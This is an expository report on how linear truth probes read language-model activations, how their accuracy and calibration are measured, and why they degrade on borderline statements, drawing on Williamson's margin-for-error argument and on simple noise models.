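# How linear truth probes degrade on borderline, ambiguous and unfamiliar statements

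## What a truth probe reads and how its accuracy is measured

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers and uses them to compute which words are likely to come next. A truth probe is a small, separate classifier that uses the numbers a model produced while processing a statement to sort the statement as true or false. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, compares this technique to the way neuroscientists run pattern classifiers over brain scans to work out what a brain represents. Probing a model is easier because the value of every artificial neuron is available exactly. Probes do well on plain statements of fact. One by Bürger and colleagues, cited in the overview, sorted unambiguous truths and lies with 94% accuracy. How probes behave on less clear-cut statements is much less settled.

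### From a statement to a score

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, put statements like "The city of Paris is in France." through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The software first splits each statement into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with the full stop as a separate token. Each token starts out as a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through 32 layers, and each layer adds something to every vector, using only the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at the final full stop can therefore carry information about the whole sentence. Poulis and colleagues copy that vector at a chosen layer, and this report calls it the activation, h.

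Experiments support reading at the full stop. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave a model a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced single activations with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Swaps at the city's name, the statement's last word and the full stop pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". In the largest model they tried, LLaMA-2-70B, the effect at the end of the statement appeared for cities but not for Spanish translations, so reading at the full stop is a good choice but is not guaranteed to work.

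The probe itself is one line of arithmetic:

s = w·h + b

The probe multiplies each number in h by the matching number in the vector w, called the truth direction, then adds up the products and the constant b to get the probe score s. It labels the statement "true" if s is above the threshold of zero and "false" if s is below it. To get a number that looks like a probability, researchers pass the score through σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps a score of zero to 0.5 and large positive scores to nearly 1.

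Each layer of a model gives its own truth direction. Poulis and colleagues separated true from false city statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward, but the directions they found in early layers were quite different from those in late layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model it tested.

### Two ways to find the direction

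Researchers need statements with known labels to find w. Poulis and colleagues used 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true. They trained on 1,116 and kept the rest for testing.

Training a logistic probe starts from an arbitrary w and adjusts it in small steps to reduce a penalty. If the probe gives a statement probability p of being true, the penalty is −log p when the statement is true and −log(1 − p) when it is false, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. A mean-difference probe, which Marks and Tegmark call "mass-mean", computes w directly by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones: w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried both kinds of probe on medical questions and put the mean-difference probe's threshold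 halfway between the two averages.

The methods can give different directions, as an invented example with two numbers per activation instead of 4,096 shows. Suppose two true statements have activations (3, 1) and (1, −1), and two false ones have (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). The averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the mean-difference direction is (4, 0) and the threshold stays at zero. Logistic regression, if it runs long enough, approaches the direction (1, −1), which leaves the widest gap between the two groups.

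| Statement | Activation | Mean-difference score | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, training | (3, 1) | 12 | 2 |
| True, training | (1, −1) | 4 | 2 |
| False, training | (−1, 1) | −4 | −2 |
| False, training | (−3, −1) | −12 | −2 |
| True, new | (1, 2) | 4 | −1 |
| True, new | (−0.5, −2.5) | −2 | 2 |

Both probes classify all four training statements correctly, so the training data can't show which one to prefer. Within each group, the two numbers rise and fall together because of some feature unrelated to truth, perhaps sentence length. The logistic probe has learned to cancel that feature, so it correctly classifies the last statement in the table, where the feature is stronger. It misclassifies (1, 2), where the two numbers no longer follow that pattern. The mean-difference probe gets (1, 2) right and the last statement wrong.

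Marks and Tegmark describe this situation and lean towards the mean difference. In their larger models, mean difference and logistic regression classified about equally well, but the mean-difference direction had more effect on the model's behaviour. Adding it to the activations of false statements in LLaMA-2-13B moved the model's answers 85% of the way to those it gives for true statements, while the logistic direction from the same training data moved them 33% of the way. Curved boundaries seem to add little, since Mishra and colleagues found no meaningful gain from replacing the linear probe with a small neural network.

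### Where the method came from

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to find what models know, "distinct from what they say", without using any labels. Burns and colleagues answered each question both "Yes" and "No" and searched for a direction that gave the two versions probabilities summing to one. A probe that always gave 0.5 would pass that test, so they added a second penalty to push the probabilities towards 0 or 1. They note that this penalty amounts to imposing the law of excluded middle, the rule that every statement is either true or false. Across ten datasets the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers.

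Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, returned to training with labels. They wrote roughly 6,000 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a small neural network rather than a linear probe on five topics at a time, and tested it on the sixth. Accuracy averaged 71% for one language model and 83% for another.

Marks and Tegmark then asked whether linear probes of this sort detect truth or only plausibility, since a true sentence is usually also a likely one. They trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a very likely or a rather unlikely word. These likelihood probes did well on some true/false datasets but worse than chance on others, notably where likelihood does not track truth. Likelihood and truth correlate at 0.85 for plain city statements, but at −0.63 for statements that a city is *not* in some country.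 A good truth probe must therefore measure something besides likelihood. Marks and Tegmark concede that their data do not rule out other alternatives to truth, such as "commonly believed".

Their statements were deliberately simple and uncontroversial, so they could not have separated those alternatives. When they borrowed a messier dataset, they kept only the statements that human labellers agreed were true or false. Azaria and Mitchell likewise removed 48 scientific facts that an annotator had questioned. These choices were sensible for finding a truth direction, but they mean that the first probes' thresholds were fitted to clearly true and clearly false statements, with almost nothing in between.

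### Ranking, accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of statements whose scores fall on the correct side of the threshold. Many papers instead report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value of 0 means that the probe separates the two groups perfectly but scores every false statement above every true one.

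A probe is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often statements are true, so that about 80% of the statements it gives a probability near 0.8 are true. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into ten bins and averages the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency. Mishra and colleagues treat values under 0.05 as good and found that the raw scores of their probes were severely miscalibrated. AUROC doesn't detect miscalibration because it depends only on how the scores rank the statements. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

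A probe can also rank statements well but classify them badly because its threshold is in the wrong place. Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on sentences that a model had written itself. At one layer, AUROC was 0.76 but accuracy was only 0.64, because the classifier called too many sentences true. They used part of the data to choose a new threshold, about 0.88 instead of 0.5, and accuracy on the rest was 0.71. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports the same problem for a linear readout of a different property, compliance. When the readout moved to a new subject area, AUROC barely changed, from 0.952 to 0.943. Accuracy at a fixed threshold also held up on average, but in the worst cases it dropped to 0.556, close to chance.

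Moving the threshold fixes that kind of error, but it doesn't help when a probe can't correctly order the statements close to the threshold. A high AUROC is most misleading in this case. For example, a probe might score 500 true and 500 false statements, placing 450 of each far from zero on the correct side and the other 50 of each near zero in random order. Its accuracy is 50% on the statements near zero and 95% overall, but its AUROC is 0.995. AUROC is the fraction of true-false pairs that the probe orders correctly. The probe can only misorder a pair if both statements are near zero, which is the case for one pair in a hundred, and it orders half of those correctly by chance. In general, if the probe is guessing on a fraction q of each class, accuracy falls by q/2 but AUROC falls by only q²/2. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 could therefore be guessing on about one statement in seven.

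A probe's accuracy on statements near the line between true and false has to be measured separately. How close a statement is to that line should also be measured by something other than the probe's own score, because almost any imperfect classifier makes more mistakes where its scores are close to zero.

### Truth probes, correctness probes and reports

A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true, while a correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer is right. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, is about to answer "Sydney". A good correctness probe should flag an error. A good truth probe, given the activation for "The capital of Australia is Canberra.", should return "true", whatever the model would have answered. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, built a correctness probe that reads the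 last token of the question, before the model has produced a word. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, describe the difference as one between a question about the world and a question about the model. They also caution that a predictor of a model's success, such as a correctness probe, may have learned only which questions are hard for everybody.

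A verbal report is the text a model outputs when asked whether a statement is true, or how confident it is. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a similar but finer-grained measure, P(True). They ask the model whether a proposed answer is true or false and record the probability it gives to the word "true", whether or not it would output that word. Mishra and colleagues use a yes/no version, the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

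How much a probe improves on a model's own answers seems to depend on the model. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier reached 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b, an early open model, while prompting the same model with worked examples reached at most about 56%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real ones, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while their probe's accuracy held steady. On newer instruction-tuned models, Mishra and colleagues found that a linear probe did no better than P(True), though it beat cruder measures of uncertainty by 6 to 11 points of AUROC. Early probes probably had an advantage partly because early models were bad at answering the question.

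### Transfer tests and retrained tests

When a probe does poorly on a new kind of statement, the activations may no longer separate true from false, or they may still do so along a direction the probe does not use. A transfer test, in which a probe trained on one kind of statement is tested on another, cannot distinguish these two cases. A retrained test, which measures how well a fresh probe does after training on the new kind of statement, can help.

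Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." and tested it on lists of five cities. Its AUROC was 0.57, little better than guessing. A probe trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82, so retraining recovered most of what the first probe missed. Jafar and colleagues made the same comparison across nine collections of medical questions and found a smaller gap, with transferred correctness probes scoring 0.558 and retrained ones 0.624.

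A retrained probe can still miss information that the activations contain. In 23 of the 72 pairings that Jafar and colleagues tried, the retrained probe did no better than the transferred one. Some of their collections had very few wrong answers to learn from. On one, where the model got only 8 of 130 test questions wrong, the retrained probe scored 0.48, while a probe trained on the other eight collections combined scored 0.83.

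A high score from a retrained probe also needs checking, because the wording of the statements may give the answer away. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on the text of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without a language model. These classifiers did no better than chance on the city statements but were right 99% of the time on statements of the form "x is larger than y", so a probe's 99% score on the latter is not evidence that it detects truth. Transfer to a different kind of statement is better evidence. Marks and Tegmark's probes, trained on number comparisons, were 97% accurate on Spanish translations, while Garg's text classifiers were 49% accurate on the same transfer.

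All these results concern statements with a definite truth value, unlike "A man of 178 centimetres is tall", which makes competent speakers hesitate. A model's verbal reports become less reliable around such borderline cases, and the philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that anything that knows must be unreliable close to the boundary between, for example, tall and not tall. A truth probe may also become less accurate there. If it does, and a retrained probe does no better, the limit could be in the model or only in the probing methods tried so far.

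## The margin-for-error argument and what it predicts for a probe

Williamson set out the argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) as an attack on an old idea about the mind, that people cannot fail to know their own present feelings. He calls a condition luminous if anyone in that condition is in a position to know that they are. Feeling cold and being in pain look luminous. Berker points out in *Luminosity Regained* (2008) that having hands is not, because a blind and paralysed person might have hands without being in a position to know it. Williamson concludes that almost no condition is luminous. His reasoning depends on cases right beside the boundary where a condition stops holding, so it might bear on truth probes.

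### The slow morning

Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, gives a clear version of Williamson's example. A person, S, wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Williamson divides the morning into moments one millisecond apart, which makes about 21.6 million moments if the morning lasts six hours. S notices no change from one moment to the next. Four claims about her then conflict:

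1. Luminosity: whenever S feels cold, she knows that she feels cold.
2. Margin: if S knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next moment.
3. S feels cold at dawn.
4. S does not feel cold at noon.

S feels cold at dawn, so by luminosity she knows it. By the margin premise she still feels cold a millisecond later, and by luminosity she knows that too. Repeating these two steps millions of times leads to the conclusion that S feels cold at noon, which is false. The story stipulates that S feels cold at dawn and not at noon, so either luminosity or the margin premise must be false. Williamson rejects luminosity. Berker notes that the same number of steps could be spread over a much longer period, so the argument doesn't require anyone to make up their mind in a millisecond.

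The argument resembles the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but its premise is weaker. A sorites premise for S would be "if she feels cold at one moment, she feels cold at the next", which must fail somewhere. The margin premise applies only to moments at which S *knows* that she feels cold, so it can hold all morning if she stops knowing that she feels cold before she stops feeling cold. Srinivasan adds that the argument works even if "cold" is perfectly precise, so it needs no particular theory of vagueness. Suppose that feeling cold means having at least 100 units of some sensation. A person with exactly 100 units feels cold, but on Williamson's view doesn't know it.

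### From safety to a margin

Williamson supports the margin premise with a safety requirement on knowledge. In Berker's wording, a person knows something only if it is true in all sufficiently similar cases in which they believe it. For example, someone who correctly guesses the number a friend is thinking of doesn't know it, because they could easily have made the same guess while the friend was thinking of another number.

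Safety by itself is not enough, as Egré (2006), in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, shows by writing the two principles side by side. K means "one knows that", B means "one believes that" and □ means "in all relevantly similar cases":

Safety: Kp → □(Bp → p)

Margin for error: Kp → □p

Safety requires that there be no false *belief* in similar cases, while the margin principle requires that the proposition be true in those cases, whether or not anyone believes it. The margin principle therefore implies safety, but not the reverse. If S stopped believing that she felt cold at the exact moment she stopped feeling cold, she would have no false beliefs about it all morning, and safety alone would give no reason to deny that she knew she felt cold.

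Closing this gap requires some connection between S's beliefs at neighbouring moments. Srinivasan uses an assumption about how people form beliefs that is weaker than assuming that if S believes she feels cold at one moment, she believes it at the next. The stronger assumption would imply that she still believes it at noon. On the weaker one, someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks it holds a lot is disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. Similarly, even if S stopped believing she felt cold at exactly the right moment, there is a very similar possible morning on which she had the same sensations but held the belief one millisecond longer, when it was false. So at the last moment when S feels cold, her belief that she feels cold is true but unsafe, and therefore isn't knowledge.

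S loses knowledge near the boundary, but the argument does not require her to make any mistakes. She might have a true belief there, or she might suspend judgement.

It is also unclear whether a nearby case must be false to undermine knowledge. Srinivasan discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, in which a baseball umpire is right about every clear pitch but occasionally calls "ball" on a pitch too close to call even on a replay. Vogel thinks the umpire still knows in all the clear cases. Srinivasan disagrees, because the umpire sometimes believes that a pitch is a ball when it isn't one, though she admits the issue is murky. A truth probe with a single threshold is in much the same position as the umpire, because it labels every statement "true" or "false", including statements that are neither.

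### Berker's objection and Srinivasan's reply

The derivation assumes that S could believe she feels cold when she doesn't. Berker objects that defenders of luminosity have no reason to grant this. Many of them think feelings and beliefs about feelings are constitutively linked, so that if a person who has reflected as carefully as possible believes they feel cold, they do feel cold. If these defenders are right, there is no similar morning on which S's belief outlasts the feeling. Berker argues that Williamson can't assume the link is absent without begging the question, but doesn't try to prove that it exists.

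Williamson's main defence of the margin premise avoids this problem by using degrees of confidence, so it applies even if S believes she feels cold exactly when she does. Just after S stops feeling cold, she is almost as confident that she feels cold as she was just before. Williamson argues that this confidence is misplaced, even if it has dropped slightly below the level needed for belief, and that her nearly equal confidence a millisecond earlier was therefore not reliable enough for knowledge.

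Berker thinks this sets the standard too high. Suppose we could measure feelings of cold in units called "freezons". S goes from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon, and her confidence that she feels cold falls in exact proportion from 1 to 0. She counts as feeling cold above 30 freezons and as believing that she does above a confidence of 0.8, so the feeling and the belief end at the same moment. Berker finds it absurd to call her beliefs unreliable. A warning light that turns red above some temperature is reliable enough for ordinary purposes, although no physical light changes colour instantly.

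Srinivasan replies that confidence in exact proportion to the facts isn't as good as it sounds. If a person's confidence that a glass is at least half full always matched the water level, they would be 20% confident of this even when the glass was obviously only a fifth full. She then considers a much better judge, Henrietta, who watches a full glass drain. Henrietta's confidence that the glass is at least half empty stays near zero until just before the halfway point, then rises steeply and reaches 80%, her threshold for belief, at exactly half. All her beliefs about the glass are true. But when the glass is 49% empty, she is already 79% confident of something false, and if confidence is a willingness to rely on a claim, she will sometimes act on it. Srinivasan concludes that Henrietta doesn't know that the glass is half empty when it first becomes so. A judge whose confidence jumped from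 0% to 80% at the boundary would know, but Srinivasan finds it implausible that people work that way.

These examples don't settle the dispute. Berker's light and Srinivasan's Henrietta work in much the same way, yet we naturally call the light reliable and hesitate over whether Henrietta knows. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as knowledge. Both sides accept that unless confidence jumps suddenly at a boundary, it will be similar just inside and just outside. This part of the argument is the most likely to apply to a machine.

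### Access to one's own beliefs

Truth probes are supposed to detect something closer to a belief than a feeling, so it matters whether the argument also applies to a person's access to their own beliefs. We can rerun the argument by replacing "S feels cold" with "S believes that she feels cold" and asking whether S always knows that she has this belief while she has it.

The constitutive link is more plausible here. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people usually find out whether they believe something by thinking about the thing itself. To decide whether I believe that it will rain, I think about the weather, not my mind. If so, S's confidence that she *believes* she feels cold may depend directly on her confidence that she feels cold. She might be certain that she has the belief once her confidence that she feels cold is high enough to count as belief, and certain that she lacks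 it at any lower level. That sudden jump would block Williamson's argument. Alternatively, the two degrees of confidence might always be equal. S would then track her own state of mind exactly, and there would be little reason to require a margin to protect her from poor discrimination.

The evidence that people work in either way is indirect, so this is a gap in Williamson's argument, not a refutation of it. The argument is much stronger for facts outside the mind, and Berker accepts it for the temperature outdoors. People sense that temperature inexactly, so if somebody's belief changed at exactly the right moment, it would be by luck.

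### Three boundaries

A truth probe involves both kinds of access: the model has information about the world, and the probe reads the model's inner state. A model's credence is the probability that its own processing gives to a statement, and P(True) is one way to estimate it. "True" could turn into "false" at three points: where the fact changes, where the model's credence passes one half, and where the probe's score crosses its threshold.

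An invented example shows how the boundaries can fall at different lengths. A model judges statements of the form "This river is longer than 1,000 kilometres", each naming a different river, and underestimates lengths by about 50 kilometres, so its credence passes one half at a real length of 1,050 kilometres. Training has left the probe's threshold too low, so the probe outputs "true" whenever the credence is above 0.2, which happens when the real length is above about 980 kilometres.

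| Real length | Statement | Model's credence | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 km | False | 0.05 | False |
| 990 km | False | 0.23 | True |
| 1,020 km | True | 0.35 | True |
| 1,100 km | True | 0.73 | True |

For the 990-kilometre river, the model's credence is on the correct side of one half, but the probe's label is wrong. For the 1,020-kilometre river, the model's credence is on the wrong side, and the probe's label is right only because its threshold is misplaced. Moving the threshold to a credence of one half would make the probe's labels match the model's credences more closely, but the label for the 1,020-kilometre river would then be wrong. Researchers who score probes against factual labels measure only how well the labels match the world, not how well they match the model's credences.

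The labels used to train the probes described so far are also facts about the world, not about what a model believes. Williamson's main example, by contrast, is about a person's access to her own state. Berker's outdoor temperature example is the closest match to a truth probe's task. The model takes the place of the person who senses the temperature, and the probe is like an instrument attached to that person. If a model has only rough information about a quantity, the argument gives good reason to expect that the model lacks knowledge close to the boundary, whatever instrument we use to read the model.

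The margin-for-error argument gives much less reason to expect errors when the probe reads the model's activations. A person may be unable to tell two nearly identical sensations apart, but a probe computes its score from the exact numbers in the activation. Any difference along the truth direction, however small, changes the score. If true and false statements lay on opposite sides of a very narrow gap in that direction, a threshold in the gap would separate them perfectly.

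A probe score near zero, which converts to a probability of about 0.5, is therefore accurate if the model's own credence is about 0.5, as it might be for a claim that a certain river is longer than 1,000 kilometres. The probe will mislabel about half of such statements, but those errors come from the model's uncertainty. The probe would be at fault if it gave the same score to a statement in which the model had high credence. To tell these cases apart, researchers need an estimate of the model's credence that doesn't come from the probe.

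We also shouldn't treat a probe's output probability as confidence in Williamson's sense. Goldstein and Waxman (2020), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, define a person's confidence in a claim as the chance that they will rely on it when deciding what to do. In their example, Billy knows that 99 of the 100 balls in a bag are red, so he gives a probability of 0.99 to drawing a red one. He still buys a $1 ticket that pays $1,000 if the ball is black, so he isn't relying on the ball being red, and his confidence that it is red may be zero. Goldstein and Waxman argue that luminosity fails because knowledge requires high confidence of this kind, and their argument needs no safety principle. A probe trained to match labels produces something more like Billy's 0.99. Finding out whether a model relies on a statement would take a different experiment that looks at what the model does with the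 statement.

### What follows for probes

The argument applies only where there are close cases. A river can be slightly longer or slightly shorter than 1,000 kilometres, but "The city of Paris is in France" has no obvious series of similar statements that gradually become false. Egré restricts margins for error to the inexact knowledge that comes from estimating or perceiving. Someone can know that 5 is prime even though 6, the next number, isn't. If a probe fails on statements about primes or capital cities, the margin-for-error argument can't explain the failure.

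Even when a quantity is graded, whether there is a margin depends on how the model works. Srinivasan defends her assumption about dispositions as an empirical claim about creatures like us, and it may not hold for language models. A model that estimates a river's length from scattered clues would probably treat rivers of 999 and 1,001 kilometres alike. But a model that had memorised a list of all rivers over 1,000 kilometres might produce very different activations for the two, and the argument doesn't apply to such a sudden jump. If activations do vary smoothly with length, a linear probe's scores must too, so its scores just above the boundary should be close to its scores just below.

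A probe could give close scores to statements near the boundary and still label them all correctly. Even then, its user could lack knowledge of those cases. Suppose the probe correctly labels the statement about a river of 1,001 kilometres "true", but training on a slightly different sample of statements would have led it to wrongly label the one about a river of 999 kilometres "true" as well. A person who relied on the label for the longer river would have a true belief, but only by luck. Williamson's argument implies a fall in measured accuracy only with a further assumption, for example that noise pushes some scores across the threshold.

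The width of the margin is also a free parameter in the argument. In one of Egré's examples, a man stops being bald at 50,000 hairs and observers need a margin of 1,000 hairs, a number chosen only for illustration. They can't know that a man with 49,500 hairs is bald, because a man with 1,000 more would not be. With a margin of 100 hairs, they could. Goldstein and Waxman describe S's morning on a scale of coldness from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.01, and treat her confidence at two points as similar if the points are less than 0.02 apart. S then loses her knowledge at one step, but would lose it at nine if the threshold were 0.1. Srinivasan accepts Williamson's view that judgements about which cases are similar enough to matter depend partly on judgements about who knows what, so the width can't be calculated independently in advance. The argument is therefore consistent with a probe that becomes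 unreliable within one kilometre of the boundary, and with one that becomes unreliable within 200.

For the same reason, a margin need not be permanent. A person with a good thermometer needs a smaller margin for the outdoor temperature than a person who steps outside and guesses, and a probe that picked up more of the information in the activations could also do better near the boundary. An internal margin would be irreducible only if true and false statements near the boundary produced overlapping activations, so that no classifier could fully separate them. Williamson's argument doesn't establish that they do.

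## How noise produces a fall-off, and how to tell whether it can be removed

A probe can lose accuracy near the line between true and false even if the language model's activations separate the two perfectly. This happens if the probe's score rises gradually with distance from the line and contains some random error. A simple mathematical model shows how much accuracy falls as a result, and what else researchers would have to find before attributing the loss to the language model.

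### Accuracy and distance

Let d be a statement's distance from the boundary, positive for true statements and negative for false ones. For claims that a river is longer than 1,000 kilometres, one unit of d might stand for 100 kilometres, so a river of 1,025 kilometres has d = 0.25. Suppose that the probe score equals this distance plus noise:

s = d + σz

Here z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and σ sets the spread of the noise. The probe labels a true statement correctly if s is above zero, which happens when z is above −d/σ. The bell curve is symmetric, so the chance of this is Φ(d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. The same reasoning works for false statements, which gives

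accuracy = Φ(|d|/σ)

In the river example with σ = 1, the probe is right 60% of the time for a river of 1,025 kilometres (d = 0.25), 84% for 1,100 kilometres (d = 1) and 98% for 1,200 kilometres (d = 2). Halving σ raises accuracy to 69% at 1,025 kilometres and 98% at 1,100. But for any σ above zero, accuracy still approaches 50% as d approaches zero.

A fall-off alone therefore shows nothing irreducible, because any noisy reader of a graded quantity has one. The width of the fall-off is more informative. A user who wanted 98% accuracy would have to ignore labels within about 2σ of the boundary on each side, and a better probe would shrink that band. (Accuracy in this sense is a frequency, so it is not the same as safety.)

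The formula doesn't hold if scores change suddenly. If a language model has memorised a list of long rivers, for example, the average score might jump from −1 to +1 at the boundary. With σ = 1, accuracy would then stay at 84% right up to the boundary on both sides.

### Three sources of noise

Some of the noise in a real score comes from the sample of statements used to train the probe, and some comes from wording. "The Loire is longer than 1,000 kilometres" and "The length of the Loire exceeds 1,000 kilometres" have the same truth value but produce different activations and scores. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that true and false statements became harder to separate after rewording that preserved their meaning. Noise can also affect every wording of a statement in the same way. If a model's training text left it with an estimate of 950 kilometres for the Loire, the score will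 be too low whatever the wording.

If these sources are independent, their variances add up:

σ² = σ²(probe) + σ²(wording) + σ²(shared)

More training labels shrink the probe term. Averaging the scores of k rewordings divides the wording term by k but leaves the shared term unchanged. Suppose there are enough labels to make the probe term negligible, and wording and shared noise each contribute 0.5 to the variance. Averaging four rewordings then reduces the variance from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, and averaging more rewordings brings it closer to 0.5.

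| Distance d | One wording | Average of four | Unlimited averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 62% | 64% |
| 1 | 84% | 90% | 92% |
| 2 | 98% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

If the rewordings shared none of their noise, averaging four of them would raise accuracy at d = 0.25 to 69%, and averaging a hundred would raise it to 99%. If they shared half the variance, accuracy at the same d could not exceed 64%, however many rewordings were averaged. The shortfall that remains after averaging may be an irreducible internal margin.

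Shared noise is only a candidate for irreducible noise, because another probe might remove some of it. Suppose the score rises with a river's fame as well as its length. Every rewording names the same river, so averaging over rewordings doesn't remove the effect of fame. But if the activations also represent fame along a separate direction, a probe can learn to subtract it, as the logistic probe did with the unrelated feature in the two-number example. Shared noise is irreducible only if no method of reading the activations can distinguish it from a real difference in length.

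The table also suggests that an averaging test is better run at d = 1 than at d = 0.25. Detecting the gain from one wording to four would take about 3,000 statements per condition at d = 0.25 and about 300 at d = 1, if the gain has to be twice its standard error and the two conditions use different statements. An experiment with a few hundred statements very close to the boundary could easily miss a real benefit from averaging.

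Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they pool the signals of many noisy neurons. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that a brain area inherits noise from its inputs along with the signal. This noise looks exactly like the signal, so adding more neurons can't average it away. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* gives a formula for the resulting limit:

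I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

I₀ is the information that the neurons would provide without the shared noise, and ε is the strength of that noise. As I₀ grows, I approaches 1/ε. The rewording example follows the same formula if information is defined as 1/σ². With ε = 0.5, one wording provides 1 unit of information, four provide 1.6, and adding more can never raise the total above 2.

Shared noise is hard to measure directly in the brain, so *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* looked for it indirectly, by recording hundreds of neurons in the visual cortex of mice and checking how information grew with the number of neurons included. Probe researchers could run a similar test by plotting accuracy at a fixed distance against the number of rewordings averaged and looking for a plateau.

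### Sorting by the probe's own score

All of this requires a measure of d other than the probe's own score. Suppose researchers group statements by how close their scores are to the threshold and compute accuracy in each group. If the probe is calibrated, a fraction p of the statements it gives probability p are true, so its accuracy on them is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Accuracy therefore falls to 50% at the threshold of 0.5 for every calibrated probe that gives scores there, whatever it has learned about the world.

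A probe's calibration doesn't show how much better another probe could do. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, point out that a predictor with a constant output can be perfectly calibrated. If half the statements in a set are true, a probe that always gives 0.5 is calibrated, and its probabilities imply an error of 50%. A probe that gives every true statement 1 and every false statement 0 is also calibrated on that set, but its probabilities imply an error of zero.

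Sorting by score also puts many statements in the wrong group. In the noise model with σ = 1, about a third of statements at d = 0.25 score above 1 or below −1 and would count as clear cases. About one in eight statements at d = 1 scores within 0.25 of zero and would count as borderline.

### Independent measures of distance

The distance between two numbers doesn't depend on the probe. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked language models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. They tried three kinds of linear probe on seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These probes compare numbers instead of judging statements, but the closeness of the two numbers plays the same role as d.

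To judge which of two numbers was larger, Yuchi and colleagues used one kind of probe to estimate each number's size from the activation at its last token, then compared the estimates. This method deteriorated once the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than guessing below a difference of about 15%. Better probes removed part of this fall-off, although it looks like an effect of the small margin between the numbers. A probe that read the end of the whole question and estimated the ratio of the two numbers was more accurate at every ratio in every model. A classifier that read the same position and predicted only which number was larger also made more mistakes on close pairs, but for four of the seven models it held up much better than either method of estimation.

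So in those four models, most of the original fall-off came from the choice of activation and of what the probe had to predict. The classifier's remaining errors on close pairs may also be reducible, since Yuchi and colleagues didn't try every combination of layer, token and probe type.

Researchers usually need human judgements to measure how borderline a vague statement is. For "A man of 178 centimetres is tall", they can ask many competent speakers and measure how far the votes are from an even split. Small panels make a statement look less borderline than it is. If the whole population of speakers divides evenly, a panel of five cannot, and its minority averages only 31% of the votes. With fifty voters the average is 44%. Ushio and colleagues prove that this kind of bias always makes the estimated disagreement too low, and that it shrinks most slowly near an even split.

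Votes can also measure the wrong thing. Ushio and colleagues discuss a set of 10,000 small photographs, each with about 50 human votes on what it shows. The voters' disagreement implied a minimum error rate higher than the rate a vision model had already achieved. The voters had seen shrunken images, whereas the original labels came from a process that started with larger ones. Similarly, people who disagree about whether the Loire is longer than 1,000 kilometres probably don't know its length. Human agreement is a reasonable measure of distance for "tall", but for rivers the length itself is better.

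### The lowest achievable error

Suppose that 70% of the statements that produce a certain activation are true. Any reader of that activation should answer "true" and will be wrong 30% of the time. More generally, let η(h) be the probability that a statement with activation h is true. The lowest achievable error, which statisticians call the Bayes error, is the average of the smaller of the two probabilities:

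lowest error = E[min(η(h), 1 − η(h))]

To study a margin, researchers would take this average only over statements close to the boundary. Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao (2022) note in *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* that if true and false are equally likely for some activation, every classifier has the same expected error there.

Taken literally, this definition implies that the lowest error is zero if each activation belongs to only one statement and that statement is definitely true or definitely false, because η(h) is then always 1 or 0. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different texts lead to different activations in standard language models. They found no exception in billions of comparisons across six models, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations.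 But reaching zero error this way would require reconstructing a statement such as "The Loire is longer than 1,000 kilometres" and looking up the river's length in an atlas, which would reveal nothing about what the language model had worked out.

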